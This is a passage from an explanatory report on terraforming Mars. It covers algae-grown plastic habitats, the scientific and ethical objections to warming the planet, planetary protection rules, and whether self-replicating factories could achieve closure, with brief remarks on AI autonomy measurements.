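Wordsworth and Cockell describe habitats with several degrees of independence. In the simplest version, microbes or plants supply the raw material and ordinary machinery turns it into walls. A more independent habitat would grow its own walls, as plant cells do, and absorb new material from the soil around it. Wordsworth and Cockell find no physical or chemical reason why this couldn't work, though they say they may have underestimated the difficulties. No known organism builds anything like such a habitat, so current experiments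 focus on the simplest version.

People could grow habitats on Mars without committing to changing the whole planet. Wordsworth and Cockell call terraforming "phenomenally resource-intensive" and irreversible, and say that living habitats would raise no more environmental concern than any human mission. Stork and DeBenedictis also consider a network of self-expanding greenhouses worthwhile in itself, but they list how organisms could grow their own insulation among the main unknowns.

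### Growing habitats from plastic

The plan is to grow algae or plants under a clear plastic cover, use them to make ingredients for more plastic, and 3D-print another habitat. Some of the organisms would then move into the new habitat, and the cycle would repeat.

Wordsworth, Quayum and colleagues (2025) tested the first part of this in *Biomaterials for organically generated habitats beyond Earth*. They printed a container from polylactic acid (PLA), a common plastic made from plant sugars. It held about a tenth of a litre and had walls 1 millimetre thick. They put green algae inside and placed the container in a chamber filled with carbon dioxide at Martian pressure. Over ten days the algae grew almost as well as a control batch in ordinary air. At their fastest, they doubled in less than a day. Sensors then showed the algae producing oxygen when the lamp was on and consuming it in the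 dark.

The experiment shows that thin bioplastic can solve the pressure problem. It did not test the cold, because the team kept the habitat at about 23 °C. The algae also lived in a prepared nutrient solution instead of Martian soil. The printed walls leaked until the team sealed them with wax and resin. Even the sealed walls let in carbon dioxide, which fed the algae, but on Mars they could also let water out.

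Only about 29 per cent of the lamp's light got through the walls. This was enough for the algae, and sunlight on Mars is about 12 times brighter than the lamp. But a greenhouse cover also has to let in light for warmth, and Kite and colleagues want a membrane that transmits at least 70 to 80 per cent.

#### The yield it needs

For the habitats to multiply, the algae have to make plastic faster than the walls wear out. A 1-millimetre wall weighs 1.25 kilograms per square metre. If it lasts a year, the habitat has to make about 3.4 grams of new plastic per square metre each day. Wordsworth and colleagues estimate that a pond of algae 30 centimetres deep would grow by 22 grams per square metre a day. The share of that growth that has to become plastic is therefore

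3.4 ÷ 22 ≈ 16 per cent.

Kite and colleagues use this figure as their target, but it covers only the wall. Insulation made from plant cellulose would take another 18 per cent, so a habitat that keeps itself warm would have to turn about a third of its growth into building material. Wordsworth and colleagues say factories on Earth do better than either figure.

The algae may also grow much more slowly than this. The roadmap's upper bound for microbial habitats is the growth rate of Arctic tundra, which works out at 1.4 grams per square metre a day, a sixteenth of the pond estimate. At that rate, the habitat could not replace its wall every year even if all the growth became plastic. If 16 per cent became plastic, the wall would have to last about 16 years. A longer lifetime is plausible, because Wordsworth and colleagues chose one year to be cautious and PLA resists ultraviolet light well.

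If the yield is high enough, the area grows exponentially:

A = A₀e^((εG − D)t).

A₀ is the starting area, t is the time in years and ε is the yield, the share of algal growth that becomes plastic. G is the amount of material the algae grow each year divided by the amount in the walls, about 6.3 on the team's figures. D is the fraction of the wall that wears out each year, here 1. At a yield of 16 per cent, new plastic only replaces what wears out, so the area stays the same. At 25 per cent, the area doubles about every 14 months. Wordsworth and colleagues give one to two years as the shortest doubling time, at which a hectare would grow to a square kilometre in roughly 7 to 13 years.

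That is close to the one-year copying time that NASA's 1980 team assumed for its factory, and the equipment would be far simpler. But the formula leaves out the printers, heaters and robots, which would not grow by themselves. Replacing the walls over one square kilometre every year would require them to process 1,250 tonnes of plastic. Unless ships or factories supplied more machines, the habitats would stop multiplying when the existing machines reached capacity.

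#### Which plastic

No plastic yet has all the right properties. PLA is strong and fairly clear, but making it takes several steps. Algae produce sugars, bacteria ferment them into lactic acid, and a reactor heats the acid to between 150 and 210 °C with a metal catalyst. PHAs, another family of plastics, form as granules inside bacteria, so they are easier to extract, but the sample that Wordsworth and colleagues tested let through almost no visible light.

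Kite and colleagues suggest a blend of the two, or a plastic made from cellulose. They also raise the possibility of skipping extraction and using whole bacterial cells as a structural material, because PHA can make up more than 80 per cent of the dry weight of some bacteria. Nobody knows whether the material would be strong enough.

| Step in the cycle | What researchers have done | What they still have to show |
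|---|---|---|
| Grow | Algae grew for ten days at Martian pressure | Growth with Martian temperatures, soil and water |
| Extract | Factories on Earth make plastics from biomass | Enough pure plastic from organisms grown in Mars-like conditions |
| Fabricate | A desktop printer made a small habitat, which needed sealing | A larger habitat that is clear, watertight and warm |
| Repeat | Nothing yet | A second habitat made from the contents of the first |

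Success would make it much cheaper to warm large areas of ground. Kite and colleagues put the cost of a system of this kind at about $10 billion, almost regardless of the area it covers, though this figure is a placeholder because no one can price a cycle that has never run. Shipping enough aerogel for a single square kilometre would cost about $6 billion.

### Machines compared with organisms

In Science News' *Future Martians will need to breathe. It won’t be easy*, MIT astrophysicist Sara Seager warns against relying on machines for breathable air because "if one little thing goes wrong, we're all dead." The article presents oxygen-producing microbes as probably safer.

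Her warning applies most clearly to a sealed dome, where people might have little air in reserve, and less to a planet that already has a breathable atmosphere. A million people would use about 400,000 tonnes of oxygen a year, so an atmosphere with 100 millibars of oxygen would last them around a billion years if nothing else consumed it. Living systems can also fail without warning, as the one in Biosphere 2 did. A dome with both algae and electrolysis would be safer than one that relied on either alone.

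The case for machines is older. In the 1980s, Freitas preferred them to organisms because they are hardier, quicker to reprogram and able to make more kinds of things. The NASA design he used was meant to operate between −100 and 100 °C, so it could work in the open on Mars today, where microbes would need shelter. Microbes can make food, medicines, fuel and plastic, but they can't make a solar panel or a replacement motor.

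These are good reasons to use machines, but they don't show that the machines have to copy themselves, since ordinary robots can also work in the cold and take new instructions. Freitas's stronger argument is about scale. It applies mainly to making an atmosphere, where the alternative is waiting thousands of years for photosynthesis.

While Mars remains cold, organisms have one safety advantage over self-replicating factories. Kite and colleagues expect some microbes from human missions to escape, but not to grow on the surface without protection. If a cover tore, the colony beneath it would therefore die or go dormant before it could spread. Surface conditions wouldn't stop a self-replicating factory built to work in the open, and they would no longer stop the microbes if people warmed the planet enough for them to live outside.

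## The case for waiting, or for leaving Mars as it is

Both of those plans assume that somebody should change Mars. People object to this for different reasons, which lead them to different conclusions. Some would delay the project, some would allow only heated patches near a base, and others would never start.

### The record in the ice

Layers of ice and dust built up on Mars as its climate changed, leaving a record like the one in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. Koeppel and colleagues say that the polar layers cover up to 30 million years and that buried ice at middle latitudes may extend the record by another 470 million. Nobody has drilled a core from either. In 2008, NASA's Phoenix lander uncovered some ice and took the only direct pictures of it from the surface. The exposed ice turned to vapour within days.

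Ice cores could show how changes in Mars' orbit and tilt affected its climate, and whether conditions ever suited life. Scientists would need more than one core, because they have to compare the layers from place to place, and ice probably lies at or below the surface of about half the planet. Koeppel and colleagues expect planet-wide warming to melt or vaporise the ice within a few years. Water would also alter minerals that have stayed dry for billions of years, and complex molecules preserved in the ground would start to react.

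Koeppel and colleagues' estimate of "a few years" is probably right only for shallow ice, since warmth would take decades to reach 10 metres down. The polar layers might last much longer under an engineered aerosol, unless people also aimed reflectors at them. Scientists could therefore have more time to drill, but the record would still be at risk. Asterisk's *A future where life flourishes beyond Earth is closer than you think* (2025), an essay by Edwin Kite and the Harvard planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, says that surface ice on a warmer Mars would move from high latitudes to high ground near the equator. The old layers would not come back even if the warming stopped and the water froze again.

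In *The Ethics of Terraforming*, the philosopher Ian Stoner (2022) objects to this loss on moral grounds. He holds that it is wrong to study something in a way that makes other legitimate research impossible. For example, scientists who found an island of living dinosaurs should not kill them all to compare their anatomy. NASA planned to store most of its sample from the asteroid Bennu for future scientists, and Stoner thinks a researcher who used up the whole sample would act wrongly, however good the experiment.

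Taken literally, Stoner's principle would rule out terraforming forever, because it also protects research that nobody has thought of yet. But he accepts elsewhere that people could start changing the Martian climate once doing so no longer prevented important questions from being answered. The scientific argument therefore supports a long delay more than a permanent ban. It is also compatible with heating a few small patches, which would destroy little of the record.

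Many supporters of terraforming research accept the point. Nina Lanza, who signed the 2026 roadmap, said in Live Science's *Turning the Red Planet green?* that terraforming would end the opportunity to study Mars as it is. They reply that studying how to warm Mars does not warm it, and that some of the same missions would serve both camps. Koeppel and colleagues want to fly the International Mars Ice Mapper (a radar orbiter) and Mars Life Explorer, which would drill into the ground. Stork and DeBenedictis list both among the missions that would help efforts to make Mars green. However, both are still concepts, and NASA cancelled its Mars Sample Return campaign in January 2026. Terraforming could be delayed for a long time if it has to wait for these missions.

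### Whether anything already lives there

Mars once had rivers. If life began then, some of it may have retreated to places that stayed habitable. Kite and colleagues mention the possibility of microbes deep underground and of spores that lie dormant in the soil between rare appearances of liquid water. Koeppel and colleagues suggest that the ice, and any salty liquid around its edges, may be the most promising habitat. The astrophysicist Erika Nesvold warns in *The Thorny Ethics of Planetary Engineering* that terraforming could wipe out whole ecosystems before anyone detected them. Flowing water and new chemical reactions could then destroy the evidence that they had existed.

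The danger depends partly on how deep the organisms live. Heat would take tens of thousands of years to spread through a kilometre of rock, so a warmer surface would not quickly affect life at that depth. Meltwater could carry microbes from Earth down much sooner, and Kite and colleagues accept that these microbes might outcompete native life. Near the surface, warming alone might either kill or help organisms adapted to the cold.

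Carl Sagan thought that if Mars has life, "we should do nothing with Mars", even if the Martians are only microbes. Christopher McKay, a planetary scientist who has studied terraforming since the 1980s, thinks people should instead change the planet to help the native life flourish. Stoner finds this the most plausible argument for intervening. He compares it to the case for repairing a unique wetland drained by a small earthquake. If people could seal the crack, they probably should. But a climate restored for Martian microbes might still be deadly to humans, so this would not be terraforming in the usual sense.

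The space ethicist Kelly Smith doubts that microbes deserve so much consideration. He told Nesvold that the argument for leaving Mars alone requires putting microbes on roughly the same level as human beings. Nesvold adds that people would gladly exterminate the bacterium that causes cholera, but points out that Martian microbes pose no danger to anyone. Sagan's argument does not require treating microbes as equal to people. He valued an independent form of life as "a treasure beyond assessing", and people can think something is too rare to destroy without ranking it alongside a person.

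In practice, discovering life on Mars would stop most plans. Kite and colleagues say it would put terraforming on "long-term pause". It is harder to decide what to do if scientists keep looking and find nothing.

### How much searching is enough

Kite and Wordsworth propose three principles for research in Asterisk, and the 2026 roadmap quotes them:

1. Scientists should do more to show that life is absent from a world before anyone makes it more habitable for life from Earth.
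2. They should keep learning about the solar system, and nobody should erase the Martian record before they have deciphered it.
3. Greening a planet must not irreversibly use up resources that future generations might need.

The third principle is that local habitats should come before terraforming, and that any global experiment should have an "off" switch that lets the planet return to its earlier state.

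These principles address much of the critics' concern, but they are voluntary, and they come from people who hope to do the research. Breathable air, the goal of the most ambitious form of terraforming, would require burying vast amounts of organic matter or permanently changing the iron and sulphur compounds that take up the leftover hydrogen. If later generations might want those materials, the third principle would seem to forbid it.

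The first principle sets no threshold for how sure people should be that Mars is lifeless, though Kite and colleagues give numerical limits for how many particles may clump. They expect confidence to grow with the number, quality and breadth of negative results, as it did for the Moon. The roadmap calls for looking in more places, drilling deeper and bringing samples back. Kite and Wordsworth estimate that, for a few billion dollars, robots could search most of the remaining places where life might exist.

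Counting missions would be a poor standard. Suppose that P is the chance that Mars has life, and d is the chance that a single mission would find it if it were there. After n independent searches that find nothing, the chance that Mars has life is

P(1 − d)ⁿ / [P(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − P].

If there is a 10 per cent chance that Mars has life, and each mission has an even chance of finding any that exists, four missions that find nothing reduce the chance of life to about 0.7 per cent. If any life is so deep that each mission has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it, the same four results reduce the figure only to about 8 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show why a useful standard for ruling out life would have to specify which habitats to search and how deep to drill.

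Early warming equipment could help with the search for life. Kite and colleagues suggest melting ice under a greenhouse membrane and watching whether dormant spores begin to grow. The equipment would have to be extremely clean, because a microbe from Earth might grow there too.

Some supporters would bring organisms to Mars before such a search is complete. Stork and DeBenedictis list a lander for 2031 that would test particles and grow organisms on Martian materials. A sealed experiment would not necessarily break the first principle, but a leak could make the results of later searches for life harder to interpret.

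### Mars as a wilderness

Stoner also argues for preserving Mars as a wilderness, whether or not anything lives there. He thinks anyone who would object to irrigating White Sands or planting forests in Death Valley already accepts that greening a barren place can be wrong. He borrows three reasons from the philosopher Holmes Rolston for protecting a place: it is an exotic extreme, has historical value, or is beautiful. Mars has a canyon, Valles Marineris, about ten times as long and wide as the Grand Canyon, and ancient "ghost dunes" in Hellas that preserve the shapes of an earlier landscape.

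On Earth, people protect particular places for these reasons and farm the land elsewhere. Stoner replies that terraforming can't make such exceptions, because it changes the whole planet. That is true of an engineered aerosol, which the wind would spread everywhere, but not of a membrane. His argument therefore rules out global terraforming but not local habitats. Stork and DeBenedictis describe a similar option, in which people live in outposts and the rest of Mars becomes a nature preserve, like Antarctica. Hellas would be a difficult case, because it is among the best places to warm but also has dunes that Stoner would protect.

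Stoner's third argument is that the attitudes behind terraforming resemble those of European colonists, who often disrupted lands they did not understand and failed to see beauty in what was unfamiliar. He sees the same arrogance in Elon Musk's calling Mars "a fixer-upper of a planet" and selling "Nuke Mars!" T-shirts. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, quoted in Reason's *Why We Should Terraform the Galaxy*, calls remaking planets "arrogant vandalism".

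Many terraforming researchers, too, reject Musk's idea of warming Mars with bombs. Kite and Wordsworth calculate that it would take the equivalent of the entire US strategic nuclear arsenal every 90 seconds. Stoner concedes that his criticism would not apply to people who admired Mars, regretted changing it and tried to preserve what they could, though they would still have to answer his other arguments.

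The main moral reply is that living worlds are worth more than dead ones. Kite and colleagues cite this view among the reasons for extending life beyond Earth, though they don't endorse it. The view weakens the comparison with Death Valley, because another forest would add little to a planet that already has many, while a living Mars would be the second living world anyone knows of. But there is only one Mars, and warming the whole planet would leave none of it in its present state. People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether losing Mars as it is would be worse than forgoing a living Mars.

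Robert Zubrin, a longtime campaigner for settling Mars, goes further and says that failing to terraform it would betray human nature. Stoner answers that many people are content to stay at home, and that a natural drive doesn't create a duty to follow it, since people also have drives toward revenge and war.

### A second home for life

Supporters also see Mars as insurance against a disaster on Earth. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb compares Mars to a newly found pyramid containing a vial that offers the best hope of curing cancer. Reaching the vial would destroy the pyramid and everything else in it, and the attempt would have only a 30 per cent chance of success. Gottlieb thinks the possible cure would justify the damage, and that a refuge for humanity would justify changing Mars.

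Stoner answers that Mars is probably not the best hope. Deflecting asteroids, developing vaccines faster and reducing the risk of nuclear war would cost less, work sooner and leave Mars intact. In his version of the story, researchers also have a promising treatment in an ordinary laboratory, so they have no good reason to destroy the pyramid.

Governments could pay for both safety on Earth and work on Mars, so Stoner's comparison doesn't completely defeat the argument. But timing is a serious problem for it. Breathable air would probably take thousands of years, and until then people on Mars would depend on sealed habitats and complicated equipment. A biosphere of microbes might come sooner, but it would also need machines if an engineered aerosol kept it warm.

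McKay's definition, quoted by Nesvold, requires a terraformed planet to stay stable for a long time with little or no technological help. A Mars that depended on particle factories would not qualify, and it could protect life from a disaster on Earth only if the factories kept running without supplies from Earth. The insurance argument therefore gives some support for building machines that can repair and replace themselves, but it doesn't justify starting the warming before such machines exist.

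### Who pays and who decides

Kite and colleagues say that warming Mars would realistically require government money. Taxpayers would therefore pay much of the cost, while a small number of settlers would get most of the early benefits.

The complaint about spending on space is older than the current proposals. ExplorersWeb's *Terraforming Mars* cites Gil Scott-Heron's 1970 poem *Whitey on the Moon*, which contrasted the money spent on Apollo with the unpaid medical bills of a poor Black American. DeBenedictis and colleagues reply that research for Mars would also help people on Earth, for example by producing crops that survive drying out. DeBenedictis also told Live Science that Mars would be a good place to develop green technology because it has no oil and no established industries to resist change.

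Those benefits may be real, but governments could also pay for drought-resistant crops directly. A better reply to objections about cost is that early research is cheap, because the roadmap's first decisions would cost about $5 million. Those objections apply much more strongly to deployment.

Koeppel and colleagues are more concerned about who makes the decisions. NASA's plan for exploring Mars from 2024 to 2044 draws on hundreds of scientists and gives priority to life, climate, geology and preparation for human exploration. Privately funded terraforming studies don't have to follow it. In *The Martian Library of Alexandria*, Roelofs, Koeppel and colleagues (2026) write that "unaccountable private wealth" increasingly drives the work. The Astera Institute partly funded the roadmap, but the roadmap states its assumptions and pass marks so that anyone can criticise them. Koeppel and colleagues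 agree that private money is not bad in itself. It helped astronomers discover galaxies beyond the Milky Way.

The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to explore space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development. Kite and colleagues expect regional or global warming to need agreement among spacefaring nations. Such an agreement would be a major safeguard, but it would leave out most of the countries the treaty is supposed to benefit. Nobody can consult the generations who would inherit the project, either. This objection supports allowing early research and small tests but delaying large-scale warming until more people have a say, though it doesn't show that terraforming is always wrong.

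### What planetary protection covers

Planetary protection is the set of rules meant to stop missions from contaminating other worlds, or Earth, with foreign life. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, writes the main guidelines. They are recommendations, but Kite and colleagues say all major space organisations follow them.

COSPAR sorts missions into five categories. As COSPAR (2021) and COSPAR (2025) describe them, three matter most for Mars.

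| Category | Missions to Mars | How it would probably apply to terraforming |
|---|---|---|
| III | Mostly flybys and orbiters | Orbiting reflectors: records, clean assembly and paths chosen to avoid a crash |
| IV | Landers, in three subcategories that depend partly on the instruments and the landing site | Tests of particles, membranes and factories |
| V | Return to Earth, with restrictions on material from Mars | Soil samples for the search for life |

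NASA says engineers clean landers with solvents, heat, radiation or gases, then sample the hardware to check that it meets a numerical limit on microbes. Kite and colleagues say that a warming test would raise no more concern than any other uncrewed payload. That seems right for a lander that releases 100 grams of clean particles. A membrane test may need more care, because COSPAR sets special requirements for places where organisms from Earth might grow, and a membrane that melts ice could create such a place.

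Kite and colleagues treat biology experiments, such as the Italian Space Agency plant experiment due to fly on SpaceX's first Mars landing, as separate decisions from warming the planet. Planetary protection categories are meant to limit accidental contamination, so they are of little help in deciding when to release microbes on purpose. Kite and colleagues expect making such decisions to become planetary protection's main long-term role.

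A bigger gap in the rules is that they cover microbes but not deliberate changes to a planet's climate. A sterile factory could in principle meet every limit on microbes and still melt the ice record. Recent revisions have not closed this gap. COSPAR (2024) reorganised the categories without adding technical requirements, and COSPAR (2026) added a framework for icy worlds, which does not include Mars. Scientists at COSPAR's August 2026 assembly began discussing what "harmful contamination" should mean there. Koeppel and colleagues want a working group to write rules on altering atmospheres and destroying ice or rock records, which governments could enforce when they license launches.

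### What changes if machines go first

Robots would contaminate Mars less than people would. Engineers can bake a robot or treat it with radiation to kill microbes, but astronauts and everything they use are full of living ones. A NASA review board concluded in 2019 that people on Mars would "inevitably introduce orders of magnitude more terrestrial microorganisms" than robots have or will. Even dead or dormant microbes that escaped could make it harder to tell whether a trace of life came from Mars.

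Kite and Wordsworth therefore want robots to search the likeliest places before people land. Spry, Race and colleagues explain in *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars* (2024) that space agencies are already preparing for crews. In December 2025, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, took up a recommendation to change the rules urgently so that crews could do science, perhaps within "human exploration zones". Crews would also speed up the search, because they could drill and choose samples more flexibly than today's robots. It is probably best for robots to search first and for crews to search a limited area later.

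Machines also carry less risk of contamination than living systems. An all-machine plan like Freitas's could bring almost no life to Mars, while growing habitats requires bringing living cells. But even clean machines can destroy evidence of native life, as Freitas's factories would by digging up the whole surface. The oxygen they released could also poison any native microbes that had never encountered much of it.

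Machines could also start changing Mars before anyone lived there and before the public had agreed to it. The 2026 roadmap guards against this by tying the pilot factory to a decision to build a human base, but self-replicating factories would not need a base. Shipping the roadmap's equipment would take decades of launches, so governments would have many chances to refuse permission, but a 100-tonne seed factory would need only one Starship and about ten refuelling flights. Once those launches had taken place, regulators who changed their minds could no longer stop the project by withholding a launch licence.

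## Whether a factory on Mars could run and copy itself

A plan to start with a single 100-tonne seed works only if the seed needs almost nothing more from Earth. Supporters of self-replicating factories and supporters of supervised robots disagree about closure, the share of its own parts, energy and information that a factory can supply, even before they consider ethics. A factory with 100 per cent closure could copy itself from Martian rock, air and sunlight.

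Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on NASA's lunar factory design, divide closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its parts from local material, energy closure if it can generate all the power it needs in a usable form, and information closure if it can direct all the work. A factory that people on Earth operated by remote control could have full matter closure but only partial information closure.

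Matter closure also requires making enough of each part fast enough. A factory that can make bearings still fails if it needs 500 a year and can make only 50. In *Terraforming Mars*, Turyshev likewise treats having enough raw material and sustaining output over the whole building period as separate requirements.

### What the imports could support

If a factory's closure is C, each tonne of new plant needs 1 − C tonnes from Earth. Imports with a total mass M can therefore support

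M / (1 − C)

of plant. The 2026 roadmap's shipping budget would deliver about 18,000 tonnes a year at the price that Kite and colleagues hope for, or 630,000 tonnes over 35 years.

| Closure | Plant that 630,000 tonnes of imports could support | Imports in each 100-tonne factory |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.3 million tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | 16 million tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| 99% | 63 million tonnes | 1 tonne |
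| 99.9% | 630 million tonnes | 100 kilograms |
| 99.999965% | 1.8 trillion tonnes | 35 grams |

The last row is Freitas's plan to cover Mars with 18 billion factories. Each could contain only 35 grams of material from Earth, about the weight of three skateboard bearings.

Keeping Mars warm would require far less closure. The 50,000 factories that might maintain an engineered aerosol would weigh 5 million tonnes, so they would need closure of about 87 per cent, assuming the imported parts last for all 35 years. If the parts wore out after ten years, ships would have to keep bringing replacements, and the factories would need closure of about 96 per cent.

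Imports also limit how fast the factories can multiply, so self-replication removes the shipping problem only when closure is almost complete. At 99 per cent closure, each new factory needs a tonne of parts from Earth, so the ships could supply only 18,000 new factories a year. The number of factories would stop doubling after about 16 years, at roughly 33,000, and then rise by 18,000 a year. Reaching 18 billion at that rate would take a million years.

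### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Freitas and Zachary cite earlier studies that found certain kinds of manufacturing in space could achieve closure of 90 to 96 per cent. Those studies looked at factories that made other products, so they are weak evidence about a factory that copies itself. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent, which engineers call "vitamin parts", includes electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but take many other machines to make.

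NASA's 1980 team also calculated whether lunar soil contains the right elements. For each element, they worked out how much soil a factory would have to process for every tonne of new machinery:

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers. Lunar soil has about 14.4 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1 per cent of the machinery and the plant recovered 93 per cent of it, R would be about 750. The factory would have to process 750 tonnes of soil for every tonne of machinery.

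A factory can avoid much of this digging by using fewer elements. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the team's design used 18 elements and could get all of them from 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery. A factory using American industry's mix of 84 elements would need almost 3,000 tonnes. In every case the team tried, 2 to 14 tonnes of soil supplied more than 90 per cent of what the factory needed.

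These results show that the elements are present, but a factory also has to turn them into parts. Each part needs a machine to make it, and that machine may have parts of its own that the factory can't yet make. Suppose the original design has K kinds of parts, and each kind requires g new kinds on average. The total is then

K / (1 − g).

The list grows tenfold if g is 0.9 and never ends if g is 1 or more. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that to prove closure, someone would have to list every part in the factory, down to the screws and springs, and show how the factory would make it. They argue only that closure is plausible.

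Earth's economy shows that a set of machines can make all its own machines, but it is enormous, and nobody knows how small a self-sufficient version could be. The team chose a 100-tonne seed partly because some of its equipment, such as the chemical plant, was already close to the smallest practical size.

#### Chips

Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, rules out making modern computer chips. A chip plant uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes, costs billions, and needs a large stock of chemicals. He proposes simpler circuits, with vacuum tubes for the active electronics, and accepts giving up present-day computers and high-efficiency solar cells.

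Freitas's factories would already be short of power on Mars, so giving up efficient solar cells would be a serious loss. Panels half as efficient as today's would double the time needed to make the oxygen.

Giving up modern computers makes it harder for a factory to run itself. The 1980 team estimated that a seed would need about 16 billion bits of memory to operate and 272 billion bits to store its own description. A memory card weighing less than a gram can hold both. With one vacuum tube per bit and one gram per tube, the operating memory alone would weigh 16,000 tonnes, or 160 times as much as the seed. Magnetic memory would be lighter than tubes but still much heavier than a chip.

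Importing the chips therefore makes sense, and it would also let people on Earth limit the factories' growth. The factories would then fall short of the full replication that Ellery and Muscatello insist on, but a project to warm Mars doesn't need it. In a project to cover the planet, though, the chips alone could exceed the 35-gram limit, since each factory would have many motors and sensors to control.

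#### Bearings and reagents

Bearings are simpler than chips, but the balls in a good bearing have to be round to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. A desktop printer that Ellery cites builds objects in layers a tenth of a millimetre thick, which is too coarse, so a factory would also need grinding machines, which themselves contain bearings.

Reagents, the chemicals that a factory uses to process its raw material, cause a different problem because some escape with each use. NASA's design separated lunar soil with hydrofluoric acid, which contains fluorine, and nobody has found a rich source of fluorine on Mars. At 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery, if a factory lost one gram of acid for each kilogram of soil, each 100-tonne copy would need 4.5 tonnes of new acid. That alone would keep closure below 96 per cent. For Mars, Ellery and Muscatello suggest hydrochloric acid, which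 a factory could make from the chlorine in common salts.

### Machines that copy some of their own parts

The best-known step toward a self-copying machine is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer whose design anyone can use. It can print the plastic parts for another RepRap, but not the metal rods that keep the frame rigid, or the motors, electronics and sensors. It also can't assemble the parts, collect its own raw material or generate its own power. Ellery regards it as a first step toward self-replication, though it prints only the simplest parts.

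Ellery and Muscatello say that researchers have usually demonstrated self-replication with machines that assemble ready-made blocks, often Lego. Those experiments test assembly, but a factory on Mars would also have to make its own parts, starting from rock.

Ellery concentrated on motors because drills, pumps, rovers and printers all need them. His team's first prototype had printed plastic parts and was driven by wires that shrink when heated. Friction between the rough printed surfaces hampered it. A version made of aluminium and steel turned, but only about once a second, because the wires had to cool between pulls. The team also considered a motor driven by quartz, which changes shape slightly under a voltage, but rejected it because quartz is too brittle.

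A conventional electric motor worked much better. Its core was a stack of thin steel layers separated by plastic to stop stray currents from wasting power. The team then printed the steel layers with a laser, leaving gaps for the plastic. To save money, they printed the core as one piece, with the layers joined by struts that would let stray currents through. Someone also had to wind the wire and assemble the motor. Ellery had not yet demonstrated printed circuits.

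He nevertheless concluded that self-replicating machines were "within reach". His experiments support the narrower claim that a printer can make some important parts of a motor. They don't show that a machine could make a whole motor from raw soil, let alone use it to build another machine. In 2020, Ellery and Muscatello still described printing motors and electronics as the key to the project.

Simpler tools might make it easier for a factory to copy itself. NASA's design used lasers to cut and finish parts, so the factory would have had to make lasers too. Freitas and Merkle describe a later lunar design by the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian that relies on casting, because a factory can cast new moulds and use them to make more castings. But casting can't make a computer chip, and precise parts would still need finishing.

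### Getting materials from Martian air and soil

The evidence is better for extracting materials than for turning them into machines. MOXIE, an experiment aboard NASA's Perseverance rover, made oxygen from Martian carbon dioxide 16 times between 2021 and 2023. NASA reported that it produced 122 grams in total, at up to 12 grams an hour.

MOXIE showed that the chemistry works in real Martian air, but on a tiny scale. Each unit in Kite and colleagues' plan for carbon particles would have to make about 3 kilograms an hour, roughly 250 times MOXIE's best rate, and run for years rather than a few hours at a time.

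Making solar cells from local soil is further along than making most other parts. Blue Origin said in 2023 that its Blue Alchemist project had made them from imitation lunar soil, by melting the soil and passing an electric current through it to separate silicon, iron and aluminium. Kite and colleagues say panels made this way could cut the cost of warming Mars to a third, but only if they are shown to work in space. They also warn that the process uses a lot of energy and that its equipment might need frequent replacement. If the factory could not make its own electrodes, it would still depend on deliveries.

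Mars has some advantages over the Moon as a place to make machinery. Its air supplies carbon for making plastics and extracting iron, and its soil is rich in iron, sulphur and chlorine. Ellery and Muscatello think nine elements would be enough to make any moving machine: iron, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, selenium, silicon, carbon, hydrogen and chlorine. They would get the nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium from metallic meteorites on the surface. These meteorites might supply the first few factories, but it is far from clear that there would be enough for 18 billion.

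The substitutes would also make worse machines. Ellery and Muscatello assume copper would be hard to reach, so they would make wire from nickel or kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Nickel conducts electricity about a quarter as well as copper, and kovar only about a thirtieth as well. Motors wound with either would waste more power as heat, and Ellery says overheating is often what limits a motor. The factory could use bigger motors, but it would then have to make more metal for each copy of itself.

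*Lunar Demandite*, which compares the materials in a spacecraft with the minerals on the Moon, also finds that local resources could supply all the working materials, with some provisos. Studies like these make full matter closure look possible on paper, but they can't show whether a real factory would make good enough parts quickly enough.

### How much robots can do alone

Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, due to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots under about 100 supervisors. It was to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce. But people would supply it with finished materials and electronics, and it would stand on a level floor. A factory on Mars would have to find its own ore, dig through ground that nobody has mined, and repair parts worn out by dust.

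Robots in space today do much less than this. Kite and colleagues give the examples of a robotic hand on the International Space Station, a system called AEGIS that chooses rocks for a Mars rover to study with its laser, and a recent 0.4-kilometre drive that a large language model planned for a NASA rover. NASA engineers checked the model's plan on a simulated rover before sending it to Mars. The drive is an advance in planning, but the rover didn't have to build or fix anything.

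On Earth, people already operate mining machines remotely in dangerous places. According to the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026), similar robots could help people work underground on Mars. Humanoid robots are improving quickly but still need a lot of training for each task. The report suggests that astronauts could train them on Mars, engineers on Earth could improve the resulting software with simulated data, and the robots could keep working after the crew left. Robots trained this way could make a supervised factory much easier to run, but the first ones would need people beside them.

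Unfamiliar conditions are a particular problem for machines that learn from data. The National Academies point out that a system may meet conditions on Mars that its training did not include, even in simulation. Engineers might then have to treat it as a less mature technology until they had retested it. But a learning system that can adapt could also cope better with surprises.

#### What software tests can tell us

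METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their autonomy in software by recording how long each task would take a skilled person and how often an AI system completes it. In May 2026, it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers results beyond 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true limit could be much higher.

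This progress matters for Mars because AI systems could help design factories, write control programs and diagnose faults. But it is weak evidence that machines could run a mine for 30 years. A programmer can rerun a failed program in seconds, while a robot that breaks its last drill may have to wait two years for another. Wear, dust and small manufacturing errors can also take years to cause a failure. A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for repairs that keep the power on.

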